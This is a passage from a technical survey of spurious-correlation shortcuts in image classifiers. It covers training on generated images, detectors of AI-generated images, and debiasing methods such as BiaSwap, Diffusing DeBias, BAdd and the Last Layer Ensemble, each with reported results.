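The order matters because the last stage adapts the network to one kind of image, and the test images are photographs. On the two face datasets, the mixing methods performed much worse as the bias increased, while the two-stage method stayed stable. With a vision transformer on CelebA-HQ, the two-stage method reached 82.8%, compared with 64.9% for balancing and 54.2% without generated images.

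Separating the sources explains only part of the improvement. On CelebA-HQ, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images and 82.3% with the two-stage method. Pretraining on generated images that were as imbalanced as the real ones gave 69.6%, so nearly half of the gain did not require balance. Prompts that left out gender gave 77.6%, probably because Stable Diffusion's pictures of smiling people are not balanced by gender.

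The evidence that the mixed networks relied on the source is indirect. When Qraitem and colleagues plotted the features of these networks in two dimensions, real and generated images formed separate clusters. The clusters were closer together with the two-stage method. Maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction showed that the mixed networks used errors in the generated images, such as a dog's paw with three toes instead of four. A more direct test would compare predictions for real and generated images with the same animal and background.

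Fine-tuning is the weak point of the method, because the real images still contain the original bias and the network can relearn it. The learning rates chosen for the two-stage method suggest that this stage is delicate, since they go down to 10⁻⁹, while those for the other methods never go below 10⁻⁷. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at 10⁻⁹ even 10,000 steps would hardly change the network. The choice of learning rate also depended on validation sets with as few as ten images in a group, where one image changes the group's accuracy by ten points.

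Using group DRO or resampling in the second stage reduces the risk. Across all datasets and bias rates, either method raised average worst-group accuracy by about three points, from 70.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods require group labels for the real images. When the generated images came from the same unmodified generator, retraining only the last layer on real images, as Basu and colleagues do, worked better than fine-tuning the whole network.

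A small real dataset and a low learning rate also limit how much the network can relearn. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) pretrained a disease classifier on generated scans with balanced demographic groups, then fine-tuned it on 585 real image slices at a tenth of the learning rate. In the worst group, its Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance) was 0.52, compared with 0.17 for a classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices. The pretrained classifier also had a higher average score, 0.83 compared with 0.78.

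### Why newer generators can make worse training data

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that newer text-to-image models can be less useful as a source of training data. Better generators may therefore not leave traces weak enough to make the separation unnecessary. They had 13 openly available models from 2022 to 2025 each generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using prompts that contained only the class name. For each model, they trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images alone and tested it on real photographs. The table shows six of the models.

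| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on new images from the same source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| FLUX-dev | August 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
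| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The decline is uneven but large. Newer models follow prompts more closely and produce images that are easier to classify, but classifiers trained on those images transfer poorly to photographs. When a prompt gives only a class name, the newer models tend to draw the object sharp and centred in front of a plain or blurred background.

To find what causes the gap between training on real and on generated images, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from both. If the removed information was responsible, the gap should shrink.

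- **Structure.** One network saw only depth maps, which keep shapes but contain no colour or texture. The gap became smaller.
- **Texture.** Another network saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. The gap became larger.
- **Coarse and fine detail.** Filters kept either the smooth variations in an image or its fine detail. The gap was larger for fine detail.
- **Diversity.** *Coverage* here means the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby, as measured by CLIP features. (Alavi uses the same word for the set of attributes that edits randomize.) *Density* measures how many generated images crowd around the real ones. Training worked better with images that had high coverage and low density.

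Generated images get shapes mostly right, but their textures are poor and they vary too little. Using a language model's descriptions of real training photographs as more detailed prompts considerably improved coverage and structure, but hardly improved texture and fine detail. These descriptions also usually mention the background, such as the lake in a duck photograph, so a user who wants random backgrounds for augmentation would have to replace that part of each one.

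These causes overlap, so the tests do not divide the gap into separate shares, but one component can be measured alone. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which compresses images and converts them back into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.5, without generating anything, and trained on the results. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 73.0% to 70.5%. This was a small part of the drop seen with fully generated images, which lowered accuracy to 45.5%. The VAE had a larger effect on a network that used only fine detail, lowering its accuracy from 51.6% to 37.6%. The VAEs of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX had almost the same effect.

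A source trace can therefore be strong even when it barely reduces ordinary accuracy. The study does not measure shortcuts, and images that are poor training data for 200 classes may still be good enough to train a model to tell two kinds of bird apart, as they were for Basu and colleagues.

### Using the record of edited pixels

An edited image provides a record of which pixels the generator changed, information that a label lacks. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) use this record to train the network to ignore certain regions.

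Their method first takes the absolute difference between each edited image and its original at every pixel, averaged over the colour channels. An automatic threshold then separates changed pixels from unchanged ones. Let K be 1 where a pixel is unchanged and 0 where the generator changed it. If the edit replaced only the background, K marks the bird.

The training loss for an edited image x with label y is

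ordinary loss + α ‖(1 − K) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖²,

where f_y is the network's score for the correct class, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and α sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₓ f_y measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty is therefore large when small changes to the new background affect the score for the bird. Ordinary augmentation leaves the network to work out from many examples that backgrounds are unreliable, while this loss states it for every edited image.

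Nagano and colleagues applied the method to edits from ALIA, a 2023 system that changes the surroundings in training photographs according to text prompts. With 839 edited images added to Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 had the following accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 62.2 |
| With CutMix | 63.4 |
| With ALIA's edits | 71.4 |
| With ALIA's edits and the gradient penalty | 80.7 |

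These figures are not worst-group accuracies, so they can't be compared with most other Waterbirds results. The gain was much smaller on datasets without such a strong background confound, at 0.9 points for wildlife camera images and 0.3 points for a collection of 200 bird species.

The penalty helps because of the record, not just because it makes gradients smaller. In a separate test, networks had to locate birds in photographs after training with CutMix, where the record of which pixels come from which image is exact. Accuracy was 62.3% without a penalty, 65.1% with a penalty based on the correct record, 60.5% with one based on a random record and 61.1% with a penalty on all pixels. The records of generated edits are less exact, and many include parts of the background or drawing errors. But enlarging or shrinking the marked region by 30% lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by less than a percentage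 point, so the method tolerates moderate errors of this kind.

The penalty does not prevent every use of the source trace. It covers only the changed region, but a latent diffusion model usually passes the entire picture through its VAE, which leaves fine traces on the bird too. The penalty also does not apply to the original photographs, because they have no record of edits, so a network could in principle ignore backgrounds in edited images and continue to use them in photographs. Pasting the original bird back over the edited picture, as some inpainting methods do, keeps the trace off the bird but leaves it in the background.

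### Detectors, where the trace is the wanted signal

For a detector of AI-generated images, the source trace is the core feature, and much of what an ordinary classifier should learn is spurious. Early training sets took real and generated images from different places, so the two groups often differed in subject, size and file format. If the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are not, a detector can score well by recognizing JPEG compression, but it then fails on a generated image saved as a JPEG.

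*Aligned training* removes these differences by making each generated image from a real one. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) passes each photograph through a diffusion model's VAE and labels the result as generated. The result looks almost identical to the photograph and has the same content and size, but it carries traces of the VAE's decoder. Every image from that diffusion model goes through the same decoder, so a detector that learns these traces can recognize fully generated images too. The method needs no prompts and skips the slow removal of noise.

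This is bias-type augmentation in reverse. A background swap changes the spurious attribute and keeps the bird, while a reconstruction changes the core feature and keeps everything else. Reconstruction could also help a bird classifier. If its real training photographs went through the generator's VAE, the decoder's trace would no longer distinguish them from the generated images. The measurements by Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this would lower accuracy by two or three points, and differences in texture and composition from the rest of the generation process would remain.

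Alignment makes the detector depend on the decoder that made its training images. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the experiment with other VAEs and found that each detector recognized images from generators with the same VAE but struggled with images from other generators. Different VAEs leave different patterns in the fine detail. *Stay-Positive* (2025) finds that detectors, including the aligned one, also learn spurious features of the real images. A generated picture that has such a feature can then pass as real, so the paper argues that detectors should look only for signs of generation.

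*Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the dependence on one kind of trace *artifact bias*. On one benchmark in the paper, the detector by Rajan and colleagues recognized 99.1% of the images made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 3.6% of those made with FLUX.1. To cover more kinds of trace, Li, Yang and colleagues add a second aligned set. A program shrinks each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, and SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges pictures, returns it to its original size. The content stays the same, but SRGAN leaves different traces from a VAE, especially in texture. Detectors trained on VAE reconstructions were better at recognizing images from diffusion models, while those trained on SRGAN's pictures were better with images from GANs.

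Training on both sets together did not combine these strengths. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the two tasks, in which a training step that improves performance on one kind of trace worsens it on the other. They found little cooperation between the tasks, but the conflict was not consistent. The cosine similarity between the two gradients averaged 0.015, close to zero, and was negative in 14 of 50 batches.

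Their method, ACEF, trains a separate detector on each set and freezes both. A small network then combines features from six of their layers and sets each detector's weight for each image. The table compares ACEF with two methods that use VAE reconstructions alone, on nine GANs and nine diffusion models. DDA, from 2025, also aligns fine detail more closely. The detectors build on DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are general-purpose vision networks. The figures are balanced accuracies, the average of accuracy on real images and accuracy on generated images.

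| Detector | GANs (%) | Diffusion models (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aligned detector (2024) | 64.8 | 75.1 | 70.0 |
| DDA with DINOv2 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 81.3 |
| ACEF with DINOv2 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 91.0 |
| DDA with DINOv3 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| ACEF with DINOv3 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |

Switching from DINOv2 to DINOv3 helped DDA about as much as ACEF did with DINOv2. With DINOv3, averaging the features of the two separate detectors gave 91.3%, so most of the remaining gain came from the way ACEF combines them. The second kind of trace also makes detection worse on some recent generators. With DINOv2, ACEF recognized 72.1% of the images from a FLUX model in another benchmark, compared with 89.9% for DDA.

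## Learning the bias from the data when its type is unknown

ACEF could cover a second kind of trace because GANs and diffusion models were known to leave different ones. When the bias is unknown, an algorithm has to estimate it from the training images. Most such methods assume that the shortcut is whatever a network learns first or most easily. They train one network to be as biased as possible, then treat the images it gets wrong as the ones in which the shortcut fails.

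### When the shortcut is the easier feature

*Learning from Failure* (2020) introduced the distinction between *malignant* biases, where training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on unbiased test images than training on unbiased data would, and *benign* ones, where it does not. Later methods rely on this distinction. If the network has to identify digits and each digit usually appears in its own colour, the bias is malignant, because colour is easier to learn than shape. If the network has to name the colour instead, the bias in the same images is benign.

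*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition for its simplified network. The network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c,

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the frequency of the spurious correlation. At α = 95%, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75%, it has to be twice as strong.

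Strength is hard to measure in photographs. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of easy and difficult features. It suggests comparing how hard it is to estimate the label from the core feature with how hard it is to estimate the spurious attribute from its own features. That comparison requires knowing the spurious attribute, which the user does not know in this setting.

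The assumption fails when the core feature is easier to learn. The deliberately biased network then learns the core feature and misclassifies images that are difficult for other reasons, such as blurred or mislabeled birds. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) argues that this case needs no correction, since a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is stronger. This seems too optimistic, because even a weaker background feature can determine the model's prediction when the bird is blurred.

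Even a malignant bias can be hard to isolate. A network's loss on an image is a single number, so it cannot separate the strength of the core features from that of the spurious ones. When the data contain several shortcuts, the first feature a network learns reveals only one of them.

### BiaSwap: swapping what a biased classifier relies on

Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, turned this assumption into an augmentation method. It has four steps:

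1. *Train a biased classifier.* It uses the generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − pᵠ)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is 0.7. Compared with the ordinary loss, this multiplies each image's gradient by pᵠ. An image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so easy images dominate.
2. *Sort the images.* Each image gets the score |c − m|, where c is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and m is its highest predicted probability. A confident correct answer scores near 0 and a confident mistake near 1. Images above the average score count as bias-conflicting.
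3. *Swap the attribute.* An image translator splits each picture into content and style. It combines the content of a bias-aligned image with the style of a bias-conflicting one.
4. *Train the final classifier* on the original and translated images together.

An ordinary translator of this kind would transfer the overall style, because during training a second network compares randomly chosen patches of the new picture with patches of the style source. BiaSwap instead chooses patches more often from positions that contribute more to the biased classifier's score. It chooses position k with probability exp(Iₖ)/Σ exp(Iⱼ), where Iₖ measures that position's contribution. In one example, a young woman becomes a young man but keeps her smile and sunglasses.

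Kim and colleagues tested BiaSwap on four datasets. The first is a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each object class has its own kind of image distortion. BFFHQ contains faces, with age as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, so most training images show young women or old men. BAR shows six actions in typical places, such as climbing on rock walls. The table gives accuracy in per cent. *Learning from Failure* in the table refers to that paper's method, which trains a second network with more weight on images that are difficult for a biased network.

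| Test images | Standard training | Learning from Failure | BiaSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, random colours | 48.8 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 32.5 |
| BFFHQ, bias-conflicting | 51.0 | 55.6 | 58.9 |
| BFFHQ, bias-aligned | 98.6 | 59.9 | 99.1 |
| BAR, bias-conflicting | 49.6 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

BiaSwap kept its accuracy on bias-aligned faces, while *Learning from Failure* lost almost 39 points. Kim and colleagues suspect that reweighting leaves the network undertrained on the common images.

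The gains are much smaller on photographs than on digits, perhaps partly because BiaSwap sorts photographs less accurately. Its sorting precision, averaged over the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups, was 97.5% on Colored MNIST but 65.5% on BFFHQ and 60.7% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Since 99% of the training images were bias-aligned, precision for the bias-aligned group must have been close to 100%. So of the images BiaSwap sorted as bias-conflicting, only about a third in BFFHQ and about a fifth in Corrupted CIFAR-10 actually were.

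### A² and DiffInject: a few examples and stronger generators

In *A2* (also written A²), An, Kim and colleagues (2022) train the generator StyleGAN2 on the biased dataset, then adapt a copy of it to only the ten training images with the highest loss. A penalty keeps the similarities between the copy's images close to those between the original generator's images, so that the copy doesn't just reproduce the ten. The researchers then find the code that makes the original generator reproduce a bias-aligned image and feed that code to the copy.

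Only six of the ten BFFHQ images were bias-conflicting, but accuracy on bias-conflicting faces still rose from 50.8% to 56.7%. BAR's training set has no bias-conflicting images, so the method found a different irregularity. Most racing photographs show one car, but the high-loss ones showed several, and the generator added cars.

*DiffInject*, by Ko, Jo and colleagues (2024), replaces StyleGAN2 with a diffusion model. It blends features of a high-loss image into those of a bias-aligned image at the middle layer of the network, during the early steps of generation. The new image takes its label from the high-loss image, whereas A² keeps the label of the bias-aligned one.

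With 1% bias-conflicting training images, average accuracy on unbiased faces was 60.7% with standard training, 79.0% with A² and 81.9% with DiffInject. But DiffInject's generator was trained on FFHQ, the larger collection from which BFFHQ comes, so its training data probably included many young men. A developer with only biased photographs does not have that advantage. DiffInject also failed on distortions, lowering accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 41.7% to 33.1% when 5% of the images were bias-conflicting.

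### Diffusing DeBias: generating more of the bias

BiaSwap and its successors try to generate the rare images. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, instead generate common ones to train a better biased classifier, which they call the *bias amplifier*.

A biased classifier is useful only if it misclassifies the exceptions to the bias, such as waterbirds on land. But when it trains on the real photographs, it can memorize these exceptions within a few rounds. Their loss is then almost as low as the loss for waterbirds on water, so it no longer separates the two groups. Earlier methods tried to prevent this with special losses, ensembles of classifiers or very short training, and some of these methods required a validation set with group labels.

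Diffusing DeBias avoids the problem by never showing the amplifier a real training image. A diffusion model first trains from scratch on the biased photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with the class label as its only condition. It then generates 1,000 images per class. At each step, the program combines two predictions of the noise, one with the label y and one without:

(1 + w) · ε(xₜ, t, y) − w · ε(xₜ, t).

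With w above zero, this moves the picture towards whatever distinguishes the class from the rest of the data. For waterbirds, that includes water.

Human reviewers judged 98.35% of the generated Waterbirds images to be bias-aligned, compared with 95% of the training set. For BFFHQ, the share was 99.7%, compared with 99.5% in the training set, a difference of only four images in 2,000. The evidence that the generator exaggerates the bias is good for Waterbirds and weak for BFFHQ, but the generator may only need to reproduce the bias.

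The amplifier, a DenseNet-121, trains on these images alone and then classifies the real training photographs. It may have memorized a few generated waterbirds on land, but this helps it little with the real ones, which it has never seen. One could also prevent direct memorization by training the amplifier on half of the real photographs and scoring the other half, then swapping the halves. Ciranni and colleagues do not report a comparison with this simpler method, so it is unclear how much the generator contributes.

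They use the amplifier's losses in two ways. The two-step version marks a photograph as bias-conflicting if the amplifier misclassifies it and its loss exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations. Group DRO then trains the final classifier with these estimated groups. The joint version instead multiplies the final classifier's loss on each image by

r = L_amp / (L_final + L_amp),

where L_amp is the amplifier's loss on the image and L_final is the final classifier's. If a waterbird on land has losses of 3 and 1, its weight is 0.75. For a waterbird on water with losses of 0.05 and 0.5, the weight is 0.09.

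The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, accuracy on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ and average accuracy for the rest. In the last row, the classifier was trained on ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes and tested on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. The third column shows the best result from another method that does not use bias labels.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best other method | Two-step version | Joint version |
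|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| BFFHQ | 60.1 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 70.9 |
| BAR | 51.9 | 69.9 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 30.3 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 37.5 |

Neither version is consistently better, and the lead over the best other method is small except on ImageNet-A. That result is notable because nobody constructed a confound for ImageNet-A. On Waterbirds, the joint version matched the 91.4% that group DRO reached with true group labels.

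Ciranni and colleagues tested the main design choices:

- **Number of generated images.** With 100 images in total, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.3% for the two-step version and 84.4% for the joint one. With 200, the figures were 87.1% and 90.0%, and with 2,000 they were 90.8% and 91.6%.
- **Guidance strength.** The two-step version scored 87.9% at w = 0, 90.8% at w = 1 and between 88.3% and 89.6% at higher values. The headline figures use the best setting.
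- **The loss threshold.** Treating every misclassified photograph as bias-conflicting lowered accuracy on BFFHQ from 74.7% to 71.4%, but on Waterbirds only from 90.8% to 90.3%.
- **Unbiased data.** On ordinary CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.2% with the two-step version, 83.9% with the joint version and 83.3% with standard training, so applying the method where it wasn't needed did no harm.

The paper also reports that the amplifier's errors identified bias-aligned and bias-conflicting photographs with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If these are shares of all training images, they are lower than the 95% and 99.5% accuracy that would come from calling every image bias-aligned. Some sorting errors arise because features vary for reasons unrelated to the bias. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) tries to reduce these errors by proposing candidate biases from several representations of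 the same images, then testing each candidate in the features of the model being corrected.

The same diffusion model can amplify or reduce a bias, depending on how it generates images. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How I Met Your Bias* by keeping a trained model fixed and changing only settings such as the guidance strength or the amount of fresh noise added during generation. Users of Diffusing DeBias should therefore check the generated images, but they can't count how many are bias-aligned unless someone recognizes the bias.

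The method also takes a lot of compute for small images. Training the diffusion model on the 19,200 faces of BFFHQ took about 14 hours on an A30 GPU. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that the quality of the generated images may fall when the training set is very small.

### BAdd: supplying the attribute during training

A biased model can also help in another way. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *BAdd*, supply the spurious attribute directly to the final classifier, which then has little reason to learn it. If h is the list of features the network computes from an image and b is a list of features that encodes the attribute, the prediction during training is

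softmax(W(h + b) + ρ),

where W and ρ are the weights of the last layer.

Sarridis and colleagues explain the benefit by looking at the gradients in ordinary training. Once a network has learned to use the background, its loss on bias-aligned images is close to zero. A waterbird on land produces a large loss, and the next update reduces the network's reliance on the background. This raises the loss on the many bias-aligned images, so the following updates restore the shortcut. With b present, the loss on bias-aligned images stays low even when h changes, so images like the waterbird on land can change h without later updates undoing the change.

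In Alavi's log-odds example, if b already contributes the background's weight of 2.94, h's best contribution is the bird's weight of 1.73.

Because b is absent at test time, a short final stage retrains only the last layer, using h alone. This stage still uses the biased photographs, so if h retains some information about the background, the last layer could learn to use it again.

BAdd needs more information than bias-type augmentation. It requires a label for the spurious attribute in every training image, or a classifier for that attribute trained on another dataset with such labels. It also assumes that the training set includes some bias-conflicting images. Methods that infer the attribute could supply the missing labels, but Sarridis and colleagues did not test this.

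With that information, BAdd reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the same as DFR. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% bias-conflicting images, it reached 59.5%, compared with 39.4% for standard training and 50.3% for *Learning from Failure*. On the original CelebA photographs, with gender as the label and heavy makeup as the spurious attribute, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 86.7% to 92.7%.

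### Comparisons with augmentation for a known type

UrbanCars allows the most direct comparison because researchers have tested all three approaches on it. The papers report how much accuracy drops when the background, the companion object or both disagree with the label. Subtracting these drops from ordinary accuracy gives the percentage accuracy on each kind of image. The first row shows the method by Li and colleagues that uses a separate output layer for each kind of edit. The Diffusing DeBias figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper.

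| Method | Known about the bias | Ordinary accuracy | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits for both attributes | Types | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| BAdd | Values | 91.0 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Group DRO | Values | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Learning from Failure | Nothing | 97.2 | 85.6 | 78.8 | 34.0 |
| Diffusing DeBias, two-step | Nothing | 86.4 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
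| Diffusing DeBias, joint | Nothing | 98.6 | – | 87.5 | 51.9 |

Ciranni and colleagues emphasize how much accuracy falls when both attributes are wrong. Their two-step version loses only 0.1 points, compared with 5.9 for the edits. But it is less accurate than the edits on every kind of image, by 4.5 to 10.3 points. Its accuracy is even across image types mainly because it gives up accuracy on ordinary images. For most purposes the edits would be the better choice if someone knows both bias types and has masks for the cars and objects. Diffusing DeBias needs neither, and unlike Li and colleagues' experiment, it needs no group labels for validation.

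The difference is small on Waterbirds, where the joint version of Diffusing DeBias reached 91.6% and AutoBackSwap, which started from a higher baseline, reached 93.0%. The two-step version relies on group DRO, so it would probably fall much further behind AutoBackSwap if the training set had no exceptions.

Augmenting for the wrong bias type can lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues compared BiaSwap, which learns the bias from the data, with restyling images as paintings, which Geirhos and colleagues had used against texture shortcuts. On Colored MNIST, restyling lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 40.8%, while BiaSwap raised it to 83.7%. On BFFHQ, restyling lowered average accuracy from 74.9% to 69.9%, while BiaSwap raised it to 79.0%. Restyling can blur a digit's shape, and it leaves a person's gender, the bias in BFFHQ, unchanged. These results do not show that BiaSwap is more accurate than an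 edit of the right type, which for the digits would be a random change of colour.

Generated images may also help a user identify the type of bias. Ciranni and colleagues had a captioning model describe images from their Waterbirds generator, without any hint about backgrounds, and counted the words in the captions. Besides "bird", words for land and water were among the most frequent. A developer who noticed them could swap the backgrounds and would no longer need the amplifier.

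## Several shortcuts at once: removing one can strengthen another

Swapping backgrounds removes only one shortcut, and photographs often contain several. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that correcting a model for one shortcut can make it more vulnerable to another. They called this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game. A developer who tests only for the corrected shortcut will not notice the problem.

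### Two shortcuts in the same picture

The clearest early evidence comes from UrbanCars, where the background and a companion object each agree with the car's label in 95% of training images. An attribute is *reversed* if it disagrees with the label. The table shows accuracy on images with the same proportions as the training set, and how many percentage points it changes when one or both attributes are reversed.

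| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Replacing the surroundings or covering the car | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
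| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With standard training, reversing both attributes lowers accuracy by far more than the sum of the drops from reversing each one alone. If only one is reversed, the other still points to the correct label and can help the car's shape outweigh the reversed one.

Group DRO with background labels made the network more robust to reversed backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from a reversed object. Object labels had the opposite effect. All four group-label methods that Li and colleagues tested showed this pattern when given labels for only one attribute. However, accuracy on images with both attributes reversed always improved, rising from about 28% to about 40% for group DRO.

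When a method infers the shortcut from a partly trained network, its correction depends on when that network stops training. After one pass through the data, the standard network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were roughly 71%. JTT trains a second network with more weight on the first one's errors. Stopping the first network after one pass increased the loss from a reversed object to 13.3 points, and stopping it after two increased the loss from a reversed background to 23.3.

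The evidence that targeted edits have this effect is weaker. With the method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (third row of the table), accuracy on reversed backgrounds fell only from 82.3% to 80.8%. Alavi's rebuilt version of the dataset has 250 such test images, so the difference would be about four images. CutMix, which does not target any particular shortcut, had a much larger effect, nearly tripling the accuracy loss from reversed backgrounds.

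### Three shortcuts on ImageNet

Li and colleagues then tested edits against three shortcuts that arise naturally in ImageNet: watermarks, texture and backgrounds. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in points, on each kind of test image. The carton column instead shows how much adding a watermark *raises* accuracy on cartons. Smaller numbers are better in every column except the first.

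| Edits used in training | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark | Cartons | Painted style | Drawings and other renditions | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 76.3 | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Painted styles | 75.9 | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| New backgrounds | 76.0 | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| All three, one last layer | 76.0 | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
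| All three, separate layers with equal weights | 75.8 | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 4.8 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3 | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

Each edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted. Painted styles and new backgrounds both raised the carton figure from 30 to 36, which Li and colleagues attribute to watermarks that stay visible, or even become more prominent, after the edit. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the rise amounts to three images. Across all classes, the loss caused by the watermark grew by half a point with painted styles and shrank slightly with new backgrounds. The ImageNet results show that an edit for one shortcut leaves the others largely in place, but they are only weak evidence that it strengthens them.

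Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem in 2023. When only its last layer was retrained for ImageNet, SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, lost 19.8 points on drawings and other renditions, compared with 50.4 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. But its background gap was larger, at 10.4 points compared with 5.4. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the background gap to 4.4 points, so the result depended on how researchers adapted the model as well as on its original training data.

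### The Last Layer Ensemble

The simplest way to address several shortcuts is to train one network on all the edited images. Li and colleagues argue that different edits can conflict, as when restyling makes a watermark more visible. Their Last Layer Ensemble shares most of the network but separates the final decision:

1. *Edit the images.* Each known shortcut has its own edit, and some images stay unedited. For the three ImageNet shortcuts, this gives four kinds of training image.
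2. *Train one last layer per kind.* All the layers use the same features, but each learns the labels from only one kind of image.
3. *Train a shift classifier.* This additional layer learns to recognize which edit, if any, produced an image.
4. *Combine the predictions.* For a new image x, the final scores are

   Σ P(d | x) · f_d(x),

   where f_d(x) is the list of class scores from the layer for edit d, and P(d | x) is the probability that the shift classifier gives to that edit.

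If a test photograph has a watermark, the shift classifier should give most of the weight to the layer trained on random watermarks. On UrbanCars, the earlier layers also train, but training the shift classifier does not update them, because the shared features could otherwise become specialized in recognizing edits.

The last three rows of the ImageNet table show how much each part contributes. A single last layer trained on all the edits already removed most of the reliance on the watermark. Adding a penalty for predictions that differ between edits of the same photograph made four of the five shortcut measures worse. Separate layers with equal weights did much worse on watermarks, so the ensemble depends heavily on recognizing the edit.

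This dependence could be a weakness on natural images. Compared with a single last layer, the full ensemble loses almost six points less on photographs in a painted style, which resemble its training edits, but over two points more on drawings, toys and other real renditions. This may be because the shift classifier recognizes the painted style but not the natural variation. The classifier might likewise send a photograph of a cow on a beach to the layer trained on unedited images, because the photograph has no traces of a pasted background.

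The method works with stronger networks. With features from MAE, a large vision transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, it reduced the accuracy drop caused by watermarks from 4.4 to 1.7 points and the carton figure from 22 to 12. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

### Why removing a helpful shortcut causes errors

Alavi explains these results with the linear model in which each attribute's weight is its log-odds. With several attributes, the total for an image is

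core weight + weights of the shortcuts that agree with the label − weights of the reversed shortcuts.

Attributes that the edits randomize have zero weight. The classifier is right if the total is positive. As before, the rule assumes that the attributes are independent once the label is known. It also assumes that the edits randomize all the chosen attributes in every training image. If the edits randomize only one of them in each image, all the chosen attributes keep some weight.

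In the bird example, the shape has a weight of 1.73 and the background 2.94. Suppose the images also have a watermark that agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.20. The table gives the totals for a bird with a clearly visible shape.

| Randomized in training | Neither reversed | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.87 | 0.99 | 2.47 | −3.41 |
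| Background | 3.93 | 3.93 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Watermark | 4.67 | −1.21 | 4.67 | −1.21 |
| Both | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

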